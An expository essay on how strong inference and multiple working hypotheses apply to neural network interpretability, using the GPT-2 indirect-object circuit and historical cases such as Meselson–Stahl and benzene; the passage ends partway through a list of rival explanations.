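# Strong inference and multiple working hypotheses in neural network interpretability

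## What does an interpretability study claim, and how is the claim usually tested?

Strong inference and multiple working hypotheses are methods for deciding between explanations. In both, a researcher writes down several explanations of the same observation before testing any, then looks for results that would rule some out. The geologist Thomas Chamberlin described multiple working hypotheses in 1890, and the physicist John Platt described strong inference in 1964. Both methods are relevant to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks turn inputs into outputs, because a researcher who sees a network give the right answer can usually think of more than one way the network might have produced it.

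*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) explains that developers design only a neural network's training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the network that results. An interpretability study tries to recover the network's mechanism after training, meaning the steps that turn an input into an output and the parts that carry them out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces such attempts back to the 1980s and earlier, long before the field had its present name.

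### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs on a large set of examples are good enough, and after that the parameters stay fixed. The calculation proceeds in stages, or layers, each working on the results of the layers before it. Running the trained network on an input produces many intermediate values, called activations, which change with every input. Most interpretability work consists of reading activations or changing them.

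Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A higher logit means the model considers that token more likely to come next. At each position in the text, the model keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information between positions, so a head at the end of a sentence can retrieve a name from the beginning. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

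Sharkey and colleagues warn that heads, and the single neurons inside an MLP, may not be the natural units of explanation. A single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. The claim "this head does X" therefore assumes a particular way of dividing up the network, and that assumption could be wrong even if every measurement is right.

### Where the work happens and what the work is

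*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into a "what" and a "where". The what is the sequence of steps the network carries out. In a vision network that recognises rectangles, for example, some modules might detect edges, others might detect right angles, and a last component might check for four right angles. The where is the set of neurons that carry out each step, with a rule for reading them (which activation values mean "right angle here"). In this field, a circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

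A researcher may find the right neurons but misread what they compute, or guess the right algorithm but attribute it to the wrong neurons. Some researchers first look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then interpret it. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for values that respond to intervention as the algorithm's variables would. The first approach can produce strong evidence about where the computation happens but rather weak evidence about which algorithm it follows.

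### Four tools and the claims they support

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that people often take good performance to mean that the information in the activations is readable or extractable. That is a fair reading, but the network may not use the information. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment that deleted specific linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations and measured how well the model did its ordinary task. Deleting information that a probe could predict accurately did not always have a large effect on the model's performance.

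Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal, where a model declines a request, as an example. A probe on one layer might predict refusal accurately, but it would be just as accurate if some other concept in an earlier layer caused both the refusal and the activations the probe reads.

In ablation, the researcher intervenes in the network by removing a component's contribution or replacing it with a neutral value, then sees how the output changes. The neutral value can be zero, though zero has no special status in the network. It can also be the component's average over a set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across those inputs but keeps what they share.

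Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites some activations with the saved ones. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", those activations are related to the landmark. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the patch doesn't change how the model processes those shared features. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where the model stores the language.

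The direction of an activation patch determines which claim it tests. Copying activations from a normal run into a run on an altered prompt tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying activations from the altered run into the normal one tests whether the normal activations are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit in which either of two components is enough to produce the output. Restoring either component brings the behaviour back, but disrupting just one has no effect because the other still works. A researcher who only disrupted components one at a time would therefore conclude that neither mattered.

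Ablation and patching support a claim about the effect of an intervention on the tested prompts. In the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues accept the conclusion that changing these activations changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that a patch can even work through a route the network does not normally use.

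Sparse autoencoders address the problem of neurons that respond to too many things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts an activation h into a long list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as b + Dz. Here b is a constant offset, and each column of D is a direction called a feature. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many features at once. A researcher then looks at the text on which a feature is active and gives the feature a name, such as "sentiment".

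A feature's name supports less than it appears to. Joshi and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders give one sparse description of the activations but don't show that it is the only one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists as a known limitation that they find features even in transformers with random parameters, which have learned nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes three things that a sentiment feature might do: predict sentiment, help someone steer the model's sentiment, or take part in the model's own sentiment decision. Each needs its own test, and for the third, the survey's strongest grade of evidence includes tests of alternative computational pathways.

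### A circuit for finding the indirect object

The standard example of a full mechanistic claim comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) call its circuit the most studied in any language model. The study's task was still appearing in new work in 2026, including *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*.

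The task is to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

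"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. It locates this algorithm in 26 attention heads, grouped into seven classes.

| Class of head | Number | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
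| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route, using what the Previous Token heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Steer the Name Mover heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Push the score of the copied name down, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying when someone ablates the Name Mover heads |

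Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that alters only the direct route from one component to another, to find which heads feed the output, then which heads feed those. To test whether the Name Mover heads copy names, they fed in a name and checked whether it was among the five highest-scoring outputs. It was there more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

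### How well does the circuit fit?

The main test of such a claim is faithfulness, which is how closely a proposed circuit or explanation reproduces the behaviour of the full network. Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit by replacing its activations with averages from sentences that had three different names, so no name was repeated. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which means it kept 87% of the performance.

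A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. If a network contained two copies of the same mechanism and either was sufficient, a circuit with only one copy would score perfectly on faithfulness. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads compensated. They therefore added a test of completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave similarly after any set of heads is removed from both. The circuit passed for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But they reported that it failed their strictest test, a search for the most damaging sets, which found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The faithfulness score is also 87%, but this is a coincidence, and a higher number is worse here.

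Minimality, the remaining criterion, requires that every head in the circuit be needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads such that removing the head still changed the score after that set had been removed. All 26 heads passed this lenient test, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the original score. The MLPs were left intact throughout these tests. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads explain only the attention part of the mechanism and depend on MLPs that the explanation does not cover.

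The 87% also depends on how the circuit is measured. Miller and colleagues measured the same circuit in several reasonable ways. When they ablated the connections between components instead of whole components, and only at the sentence positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Even with the original method, scores varied widely from one sentence to the next. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Ablating with zeros means the circuit must include whatever determines that the next word should be a name, whereas ablating with averages already supplies that information.

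The size of a circuit depends just as much on the faithfulness score a researcher requires. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), the standard model's circuit needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness on this task and 16,000 to reach 95%.

Even if everyone measured faithfulness the same way, a good score would not be enough to decide which of two circuits to believe. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues tested a naive circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, which by their own classes leaves 13 of the 26 heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit they were proposing. The naive circuit proved less complete when heads were removed at random or class by class, but a search for damaging sets of heads broke both circuits about equally. The two circuits differ only in location,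 since both fit the same three-step algorithm.

The best evidence for the algorithm came from new sentences. If the model works by spotting repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. With an extra sentence about Mary in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. With an extra sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The prediction could have failed, but these sentences do not distinguish dropping duplicates from counting the names and favouring the rarer one. A model that counted would behave in much the same way, with a tie when both names occur twice and an easier choice when John occurs three times.

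The study did test two competing hypotheses about one detail. The S-Inhibition heads might pass on the repeated name itself or its position. Wang and colleagues patched in activations from sentences that reversed one signal and kept the other. Reversing the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name signal lowered it only to 1.77, so both signals matter but position matters more.

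The tests of the whole circuit don't compare rival accounts. Faithfulness, completeness and minimality each measure how well a proposed circuit fits the network, which leaves open whether an account with other heads or another algorithm would fit just as well. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) object that researchers use scores like these in place of the assumptions a causal claim needs.

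## What did Chamberlin and Platt propose, and does it stand up to criticism?

Most tests of the indirect-object circuit measured how well one explanation fitted the network. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, Chamberlin thought that researchers with only one explanation usually went wrong, and he blamed affection more than carelessness or poor logic. People grow fond of their own explanations, and this changes what they notice.

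Chamberlin gave his paper on multiple working hypotheses as a lecture to the Society of Western Naturalists in October 1889, and *Science* printed it in February 1890. In 1897 he published a shorter version in the *Journal of Geology*, cutting the remarks on teaching and civic life to focus on geology. Platt quoted the 1897 version and said it deserved a reprint, but *Science* reprinted the 1890 text instead in 1965. The *Journal of Geology* reprinted the 1897 version, with an introduction by the palaeontologist David Raup, as Raup and Chamberlin's *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1995). The two versions agree on the method, though the 1897 version answers some objections in advance.

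### Chamberlin's three methods

Chamberlin describes a "method of the ruling theory," in which someone explains a new phenomenon too early, then applies the same explanation to similar cases, and each application feels like support. His example in the 1897 text is the old theory of levity, which held that some bodies rise because they naturally tend to. People could apply it to a thousand rising bodies without gaining any evidence that it was true.

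Chamberlin describes the next stage as parental affection. A researcher still calls their own theory tentative, but is "lovingly tentative" about it. They pay more attention to facts that fit the theory than to facts that don't. Without noticing, they press the theory to fit the facts and the facts to fit the theory. Eventually the theory determines what they look for, and Chamberlin sees little hope of good results unless the theory happens to be true.

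Some reformers had tried to fix this by banning theories and collecting only facts. Chamberlin thought people soon lose interest in a subject if they collect facts without a question in mind. He preferred the method of the working hypothesis, in which a researcher uses an explanation to suggest what to look at next, rather than trying to prove it. But he warned that a single working hypothesis could very easily become a ruling theory.

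Chamberlin proposed the method of multiple working hypotheses. Before investigating, the researcher tries to think of every rational explanation of the phenomenon, including those that other people have proposed, and develops each one far enough to see what would follow from it. He thought that a researcher with several hypotheses, like a parent with several children, would have less reason to favour one. He also expected each hypothesis to suggest its own tests and draw attention to facts that would otherwise look trivial, and conflicts between hypotheses to force the researcher to work out exactly how they differ.

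Chamberlin wrote in the 1897 text that "honors must often be divided between hypotheses," and used the origin of the Great Lakes as an illustration. Some geologists said that the lake basins were old river valleys whose outlets had become blocked, some that glaciers had dug them out, and some that the earth's crust had bent downwards beneath them. Chamberlin accepted evidence for all three. For instance, the debris that the ice left downstream contained a lot of material from the lake bottoms, so the glaciers must have done some digging. But he doubted that even all three causes together were enough. Geologists still had to find out how much each had contributed, and someone who had set out to defend glaciers would be unlikely to do that.

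Chamberlin admitted that his method has drawbacks. People who think along several lines at once find it hard to put their thoughts into words, and tend to say little. Students would rather hear that glaciers scooped out the lakes than estimate how much each of three causes contributed. In practical affairs, someone who responds to every small piece of evidence may waver when a quick but slightly wrong decision would be better.

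### Platt's cycle

Platt, a professor of physics and biophysics at the University of Chicago, wanted to know why some sciences moved so much faster than others. He thought molecular biology and high-energy physics were ahead because people in those fields applied an old method systematically. He called it strong inference and numbered its steps 1, 2, 3 and 1′:

- **1.** Devise alternative hypotheses.
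- **2.** Devise a crucial experiment, whose possible outcomes would each exclude one or more of the hypotheses as nearly as possible.
- **3.** Carry out the experiment so as to get a clean result.
- **1′.** Return to the start with narrower hypotheses about whatever has survived.

A crucial experiment in this sense is one for which the rival hypotheses predict different results. Platt compared the procedure to climbing a tree, where the result at each fork decides which branch to take. He saw the same structure in the tables that chemistry students use to identify an unknown sample. They add a reagent, then choose what to add next based on whether a red precipitate appears.

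One of Platt's examples was the experiment that Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl published in 1958 on how DNA copies itself. A DNA molecule has two strands, and Platt stated the question as whether they stay together or separate when a cell divides. But biologists were considering three possibilities. The old strands might stay together while the cell built a wholly new pair, they might separate and each pair with a new strand, or they might break into pieces that end up scattered through all the strands.

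Meselson and Stahl grew bacteria on heavy nitrogen until their DNA was heavy, then moved them to ordinary nitrogen and measured the density of the DNA after each generation. If the old pair of strands stayed together, the first generation should have contained some heavy molecules and some light ones. Instead, all the DNA had the same intermediate density, which excluded that hypothesis but fitted the other two. Those two predicted different results for the second generation, so a second turn of the cycle could distinguish between them. Scattering should again have given a single density, lower than before, while separation should have given half intermediate and half light DNA, which is what they found.

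Platt's emphasis on thinking before experimenting came from the physicist Leo Szilard. At a biophysics conference in 1958, Szilard said that someone doing one stupid experiment a year might need 50 years to discover how cells make proteins. If people stopped to think how proteins could possibly form, he said, "there are only about 5 different ways, not 50", and a few experiments would distinguish them. A cell biologist objected that no two cells have the same properties. Cyrus Levinthal answered that one should study the simplest system that has the property of interest.

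The historical model was Francis Bacon, who in 1620 recommended reaching a positive conclusion only after excluding the alternatives. Bacon proposed a test of whether a body's weight comes from the body itself or from the earth's attraction, which would weaken with distance. He would take two clocks that kept the same time, one driven by weight and one by a spring, to the top of a tall steeple. If the weight-driven clock slowed there and the spring clock didn't, that would favour attraction.

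Platt also offered a test called "The Question". A researcher using it asks what experiment could disprove a given theory, or what hypothesis a given experiment disproves. In the indirect-object study, patching the name and position signals does well on this test because it excluded the idea that the model uses only one of them. The faithfulness score does worse because it excludes no rival set of heads.

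*Strong Inference for Systems Biology* (2009), which recommends Platt's steps to biologists who build models of whole cells, argues that work too often stalls at one step of the cycle. The indirect-object study also stopped partway, before testing name-counting as a rival algorithm.

### Exclusion or shares?

Platt presents Chamberlin's method as the missing piece of Bacon's. If each scientist has one hypothesis, excluding a hypothesis means defeating a colleague. If everyone has several, the conflict is between ideas, and people can look for disproofs without quarrelling. But Platt left out the division of honours among hypotheses, which Chamberlin considered one of the chief merits of his method. Platt's quotation from the 1897 text skips from the sentence about dividing the affections to the sentence about each hypothesis suggesting its own criteria. The ellipsis between them omits the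 passage on dividing honours and the whole Great Lakes example.

This matters because Chamberlin and Platt expect different kinds of answer. At each fork in Platt's tree, the researcher chooses one branch. Chamberlin's geologist may find that all three causes contributed to the lakes, and Chamberlin did not consider the problem solved until someone had estimated how much each contributed. Platt distrusted that sort of estimate when the fit was rough, and said that most great scientific questions were qualitative. He compared logic to a coarse but strong box for catching phenomena and mathematics to a fine but flimsy one.

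The position and name signals in GPT-2 small resemble Chamberlin's Great Lakes example, since both contributed and position mattered more. A researcher who asked "Is it position or name?" and stopped at the first positive result would have missed the other signal. Platt's cycle can handle such cases if the initial list of hypotheses includes "both". Three possible causes give seven hypotheses about which of them acted (each alone, three pairs, and all three), before considering their proportions. An experiment can then rule out the hypothesis that glaciers played no part without having to show that they were the only cause.

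Chamberlin was himself biased toward complex explanations, though. He wrote that the true explanation of such phenomena is "necessarily complex". In the introduction to Raup and Chamberlin, Raup wonders how Chamberlin would have reacted to HIV as the sole cause of AIDS, or to one asteroid impact as the trigger of a mass extinction. Sometimes there is a single cause, and a list of hypotheses should allow for that possibility too.

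### When a prediction fails, what was wrong?

Both methods assume that a researcher can tell when a hypothesis has failed. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis in isolation, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the argument to knowledge in general. A prediction follows from the hypothesis H together with auxiliary assumptions A about the instruments, the conditions and other theories. If the predicted result does not appear, it follows only that H and A are not both true, so a defender of H can always attribute the failure to A.

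Del Pin, Skóra and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing theories of consciousness*, explain this using the example of boiling water. Few people who saw water boil at 90 degrees Celsius would give up the hypothesis that it boils at 100. They would first ask about the altitude and the thermometer.

Del Pin and colleagues also apply the argument to their own work, which tested two theories of what people see in a complex scene. The first theory holds that people perceive fragments and use cues to reconstruct the rest without noticing. If so, a picture of a red car should be a better cue than the word "car", because it contains more detail to reconstruct from. The second theory holds that people perceive the whole scene, so the type of cue should make no difference. Two experiments found no difference. Yet Del Pin and colleagues concede that they never showed that words allow less reconstruction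 than pictures. They add that their method may have been too coarse to detect a difference, and that something peculiar to their laboratory may have produced the result. They conclude that the result strengthens the second theory and raises a problem for the first. That seems about right, though perhaps a little generous to the second theory, because an insensitive experiment would also show no difference.

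Platt's case from organic chemistry has the same difficulty. Benzene is a ring of six carbon atoms with one hydrogen on each, and chemists wanted to know whether the bonds around the ring alternate between single and double or are all equivalent. Platt says that replacing two of the hydrogens with other groups should give five different compounds if the bonds alternate and three if they are equivalent, and chemists found three.

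The number five is correct when the two new groups differ from each other. If they are on neighbouring carbons, the bond between them can be single or double, which gives two compounds. If one carbon lies between them, the short route from the first group to the second can start with a single or a double bond, which gives two more. Placing them on opposite carbons gives one. When the new groups are the same, the total drops to four, because the order of the bonds along the short route no longer distinguishes two compounds. If all the bonds are equivalent, only the distance between the groups matters, and the three possible distances give three compounds.

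| Structure | Compounds with two identical groups | Compounds with two different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ring with fixed alternating bonds | 4 | 5 |
| Ring with equivalent bonds | 3 | 3 |
| Ring whose bonds keep changing places | 3 | 3 |
| Triangular prism (mirror images counted as one) | 3 | 3 |

The table's last two rows are not in Platt's account. August Kekulé, who had proposed the alternating ring, replied in 1872 that the single and double bonds constantly change places, so nobody could separate the extra compounds. He kept the alternating bonds but gave up the assumption that they were fixed, which is the move Duhem described. He could do this because the count of three excluded only the combination of alternating bonds and fixed positions. His revision had merit, since the modern view that the bonds are equivalent is closer to his revised ring than to his original.

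In practice, a failed prediction counts much more against a hypothesis than against the auxiliary assumptions when the researcher has good separate grounds for trusting those assumptions. Suppose a researcher gives the hypothesis probability h and, independently, gives the auxiliaries probability a. If both are true, a certain result must appear; otherwise it appears half the time. When the result fails to appear, the probability of the hypothesis becomes h(1 − a)/(1 − ha). To use invented numbers, if h is 50% and a is 95%, the probability of the hypothesis falls to about 5%, while that of the auxiliaries falls only to about 90%. If a is instead 60%, the hypothesis still has about a 29% chance of being true.

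Platt describes a practical answer to Duhem's problem, though he never discusses Duhem. He says that Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner, two leading molecular biologists, would write each new result on a blackboard, with two or three possible explanations beneath it or a list of what the experimenter had done wrong. He also quotes a paper that names three ways its conclusions might be invalid, then reports experiments to eliminate them. In both cases, the failure of an auxiliary assumption is one more rival hypothesis. Researchers can treat an artefact, a result produced by the method of study rather than the mechanism under study, in the same way. For a circuit, that means checking whether a result holds when the ablation uses zeros instead of averages. Faithfulness scores often don't hold up under this change. Researchers can't check every assumption, so the problem never disappears, but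 each assumption they test separately makes it smaller.

### The right answer may not be on the list

Benzene also shows the other weakness. In 1869 Albert Ladenburg proposed that the six carbons form a triangular prism. As the table shows, his prism also allows three compounds, so the count that excluded fixed alternating bonds did not exclude it. Chemists needed different evidence to reject it. Anyone who had listed only the two hypotheses in Platt's account would have concluded that the bonds are equivalent. That conclusion is close to the truth, but the elimination would have been unsound because it left out the prism.

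By elimination, if one of A, B and C must be true, and A and B are false, then C is true. This works only if the list of alternatives is complete, and O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, say that making a complete list is impossible. Duhem had already made the point about light. Ruling out the theory that light is a stream of particles would prove that it is a wave only if there were no other possibilities, and a physicist can never be sure of that.

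In 2006, the philosopher Kyle Stanford turned this into a historical argument, which he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory after rejecting all the rivals they could think of, but failed to think of a later theory that the evidence they had supported equally well. His examples include Charles Darwin's account of heredity, in which every part of the body sends particles to the reproductive cells. Stanford infers that present-day scientists are probably in the same position with their most fundamental theories.

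Defenders of strong inference tend to assume that the right answer is among the hypotheses being tested. The biologist Douglas Fudge, who wrote in 2014 that he gives Platt's article to every new member of his laboratory, says the method works only if the answer is one of a handful of reasonable explanations. He compares the scientist to Sherlock Holmes, for whom whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be the truth. That is a large assumption to make in a laboratory, and Szilard's five ways of making a protein also rest on it.

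The philosopher Alexander Bird argues in *Eliminative abduction* (2010; abstract on PhilArchive) that in the best cases scientists can eliminate every hypothesis but one. His example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked in the 1840s at a Vienna hospital with two maternity clinics. Women in one clinic died of childbed fever much more often than women in the other. Bad air over the city could not explain the difference, since it affected both clinics. Nor could crowding, because the safer clinic was the more crowded. Semmelweis finally blamed matter that doctors carried on their hands from autopsies, and deaths fell when he made them wash in chlorinated lime. Comparing the clinics also ruled out many hypotheses that nobody had stated, because the cause had to be something that differed between the two.

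An incomplete list of hypotheses also weakens some conclusions more than others. If Meselson and Stahl had overlooked a fourth way for DNA to copy itself, their results would still count against the old strands staying together, but the one remaining hypothesis might not be true. Platt partly admits this. He accepts Karl Popper's view that science has no proofs, because a later explanation may turn out as good or better, and he calls any conclusion that is not an exclusion insecure. But he also says the method reaches "firm inductive conclusions", which an incomplete list cannot give.

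In neural networks, Stanford's objection applies mostly to hypotheses about which algorithm a mechanism carries out. A researcher can list all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and read any activation or parameter. The candidates for where a computation happens are therefore finite, though their combinations are far too many to test one by one. There is no such list of the algorithms that the heads might carry out.

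### Did the method make molecular biology fast?

Platt's boldest claim was that fields that practise strong inference advance faster because of it, perhaps by a factor of ten. O'Donohue and Buchanan reply that he never showed that successful sciences use it more often than unsuccessful ones. They looked at some of his model cases and found that more faithful historical accounts did not support the claim that the scientists had used strong inference at all. They add that he ignores important advances made by other methods, and that his steps are too vague for anyone to be sure of following them.

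Platt also makes small factual errors, such as calling Bacon's weight-driven clock a pendulum clock, although nobody built a pendulum clock until thirty years after Bacon's death. That error doesn't harm the argument. A more serious problem is that Platt's evidence comes almost entirely from successes, such as the physicists who thought of a test of mirror symmetry over supper and had the answer by four in the morning. Such stories show what the method looks like when it works, but Platt did not look for people who listed their alternatives, did a clean experiment and got nowhere, so his evidence can't show how often that happens.

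Strangely, Platt did not apply the method to his own thesis. At the start of the article he names three other explanations of fast progress: the tractability of the subject, the quality of its scientists and the money available to them. He calls these important but inadequate, and proposes no observation that would distinguish them from his own explanation. Later he concedes that the nature of the two fields also played a part, since experiments in high-energy physics cost so much that it was worth arguing about them first. Chamberlin would have seen this as a case where several causes contributed and the share of each had yet to be measured.

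Davis, in *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* (2006), accepts much of this criticism but thinks it misses the point. He reads Platt's article as an inspirational tract rather than a formal methodology, and says that both critics and admirers took it far too seriously. He thinks its influence outweighed its faults. Fudge, for example, counted 1,320 citations of the article, many of them from psychology, ecology and business research, and describes how it changed his own work as a student. That is evidence that people find the advice helpful, which is weaker than evidence that it makes them right more often.

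McDonald (1992), in *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?*, doubts that anyone could establish a general advantage for strong inference over simple inference. He agrees that a test is worthless unless it could have counted against the hypothesis. But he argues that which kind of test works better depends on how the truth relates to the explanations people happen to think of, which nobody can know in advance. He also reviews an experiment in which people who ran strong tests did much worse at finding the truth than people who ran simple tests of a false hypothesis.

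These objections refute the historical claim, or at least leave it without support, and they count against any promise of the fastest possible progress. They don't affect a more modest argument for comparing rival hypotheses, which doesn't depend on how molecular biologists worked in the 1950s. If two hypotheses predict the same result, a researcher can't use that result to tell which of them is true.

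### What comes before the list

Step 1 is to devise hypotheses, but Platt doesn't explain how. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021) quotes Bertrand Russell, who thought this was the hardest part of scientific work and said that nobody had found a way to invent hypotheses by rule. Platt would have agreed, since he says that the first two steps require invention and refers the reader elsewhere for advice.

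Jewett (2005), in *What's wrong with single hypotheses?*, therefore extends the method into what he calls Strong-Inference-PLUS. In an exploratory phase, researchers start without a fixed hypothesis and collect observations that suggest some. They then run a pilot phase to find out, among other things, how much data they will need to tell the hypotheses apart, and only test them afterward. The pilot phase also helps with Duhem's problem, because researchers can discover a faulty instrument before they have a reason to blame it.

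Chamberlin left more room for exploration than Platt did. In the 1897 text he wrote "First the full facts", and "then the interpretation". Platt did allow surveys, tables and measurements "their proper and honored place", but only as parts of a chain of inference, and he complained that most small studies lie around like unused bricks. Fudge grants that nobody needed strong inference to sequence the human genome, but he expects it to be useful afterwards, once the data contain puzzling patterns. On that view, exploration and testing happen at different times, and it would be a mistake to present an exploratory result, such as a circuit that a researcher found by tracing backwards from the output, as though tests had already ruled out rival explanations.

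### Is the method a chimera?

Other critics have doubted that anyone can follow Chamberlin's advice. In a short 1990 article in *Geology*, the palaeontologist J. G. Johnson called the method a chimera and asked for it "to be laid to rest". *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses: Is It A Chimera?* replied 23 years later and quotes him at length. Johnson says that few scientists, if any, use the method, and that laboratories would waste enormous effort if each tested every possible answer. Instead, he says, scientists quickly consider the possibilities, pick one, test it and change their minds if new facts require it, which he thinks is good enough. He argues that if science does weigh many hypotheses, the whole community does so over time, and no individual scientist needs to.

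Johnson's claim that the practice is rare has some support. *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* (2017) reports that in a random sample of 100 studies, 21 tested two hypotheses, eight tested more, and the other 71 tested at most one. But Chamberlin himself complained that the practice was rare, so these figures do not show that his complaint was wrong.

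The objection about effort is better, and Chamberlin's 1897 text partly answers it. He says that it isn't always possible to give all the hypotheses equal places, and that the method does not require "precisely equable treatment". A researcher may have to follow one hypothesis for a while for practical reasons. Testing several hypotheses also doesn't always require several experiments. Meselson and Stahl tested three ways of copying DNA with one procedure and two readings. The extra effort goes mostly into thinking, and into choosing an experiment for which the hypotheses predict different results.

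The reply to Johnson concentrates on his claim that good scientists change their minds when they have to. Johnson had imagined a hypothesis that fits a thousand pieces of data until the next one forces a rearrangement of all 1,001. The reply points out that finding a new arrangement means developing and testing alternatives, which is Chamberlin's method. People who have never practised it may set the awkward fact aside instead. This is a fair point about what to do once a hypothesis fails, but it helps less with Chamberlin's original worry that a hypothesis may never seem to fail because its author doesn't look at the awkward facts.

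Johnson's idea that a community can do what an individual can't is more convincing. Raup reports that the Princeton geologist A. F. Buddington used to say "No progress without prejudice!", and a stubborn advocate may well find evidence that a neutral person would not bother to look for. For the community to make progress, however, someone has to compare the advocates' hypotheses on the same evidence. Del Pin and colleagues describe adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with opposing theories agree beforehand on an experiment that would distinguish them. In one such project on working memory, none of the senior researchers gave up their favourite theory, which fits Chamberlin's view that people become attached to their own theories, but they thought that the theories had become clearer and more accurate.

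### From a family of hypotheses to a set of models

Statisticians have a version of Chamberlin's family of hypotheses that doesn't depend on the researcher being impartial. Elliott and Brook (2007), in *Revisiting Chamberlin*, connect his method to a debate between two ways of analysing data. In null hypothesis testing, a researcher asks whether the data would be surprising if there were no effect, and takes a surprising result as support for an effect. This tests only the null hypothesis, and other explanations of the effect may never be considered. In model selection, the researcher writes down several models in advance and compares how well each accounts for the same data.

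One common measure for the comparison is the Akaike information criterion, AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters adjusted to fit the data and L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. Lower values are better, so an additional parameter improves the AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1. If Δ is the difference between a model's AIC and the lowest AIC in the set, the model's relative weight is exp(−Δ/2) divided by the sum of exp(−Δ/2) over all the models.

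An invented example compares three models of the same data. Model A has two parameters and ln L = −100, B has three and −98.5, and C has six and −97.5. Their AIC values are 204, 203 and 207, which give weights of about 35%, 57% and 8%. C fits the data best but ranks last because it uses too many parameters. If A is the same model as B with one effect fixed at zero, a standard null hypothesis test would give a p-value of about 0.08, and many researchers would report no significant effect. The weights are more useful because they show that B has somewhat more support and A remains plausible.

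Weighting models in this way is closer to Chamberlin's balancing of evidence than to Platt's exclusions, but the weights don't measure how much each cause contributed, which is what Chamberlin wanted to know about the Great Lakes. A weight of 57% for a glacier model would mean that this model has more support than the others in the set, not that glaciers dug 57% of the basins. To estimate each cause's share, a geologist would need a model in which rivers, ice and the sinking crust act together, with their contributions as parameters.

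The weights always add up to 100%, even when every model in the set is wrong, and adding a better model can reduce a clear winner's weight to almost zero. *A modern method of multiple working hypotheses to improve inference in ecology* (2020) warns that inference goes wrong when an unconsidered hypothesis would produce the same pattern as the stated one. Calculations that compare only the listed hypotheses can't detect this problem.

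## How can a researcher list the rival mechanisms?

A researcher looking for rivals to an interpretability claim can go through the ways in which such claims tend to fail. There are five main kinds of rival:

- (a) Chance, or an artefact of the method, produced the result.
- (b) The network uses a shortcut that happens to work on the test inputs.
- (c) The network uses a different algorithm that gives the same outputs.
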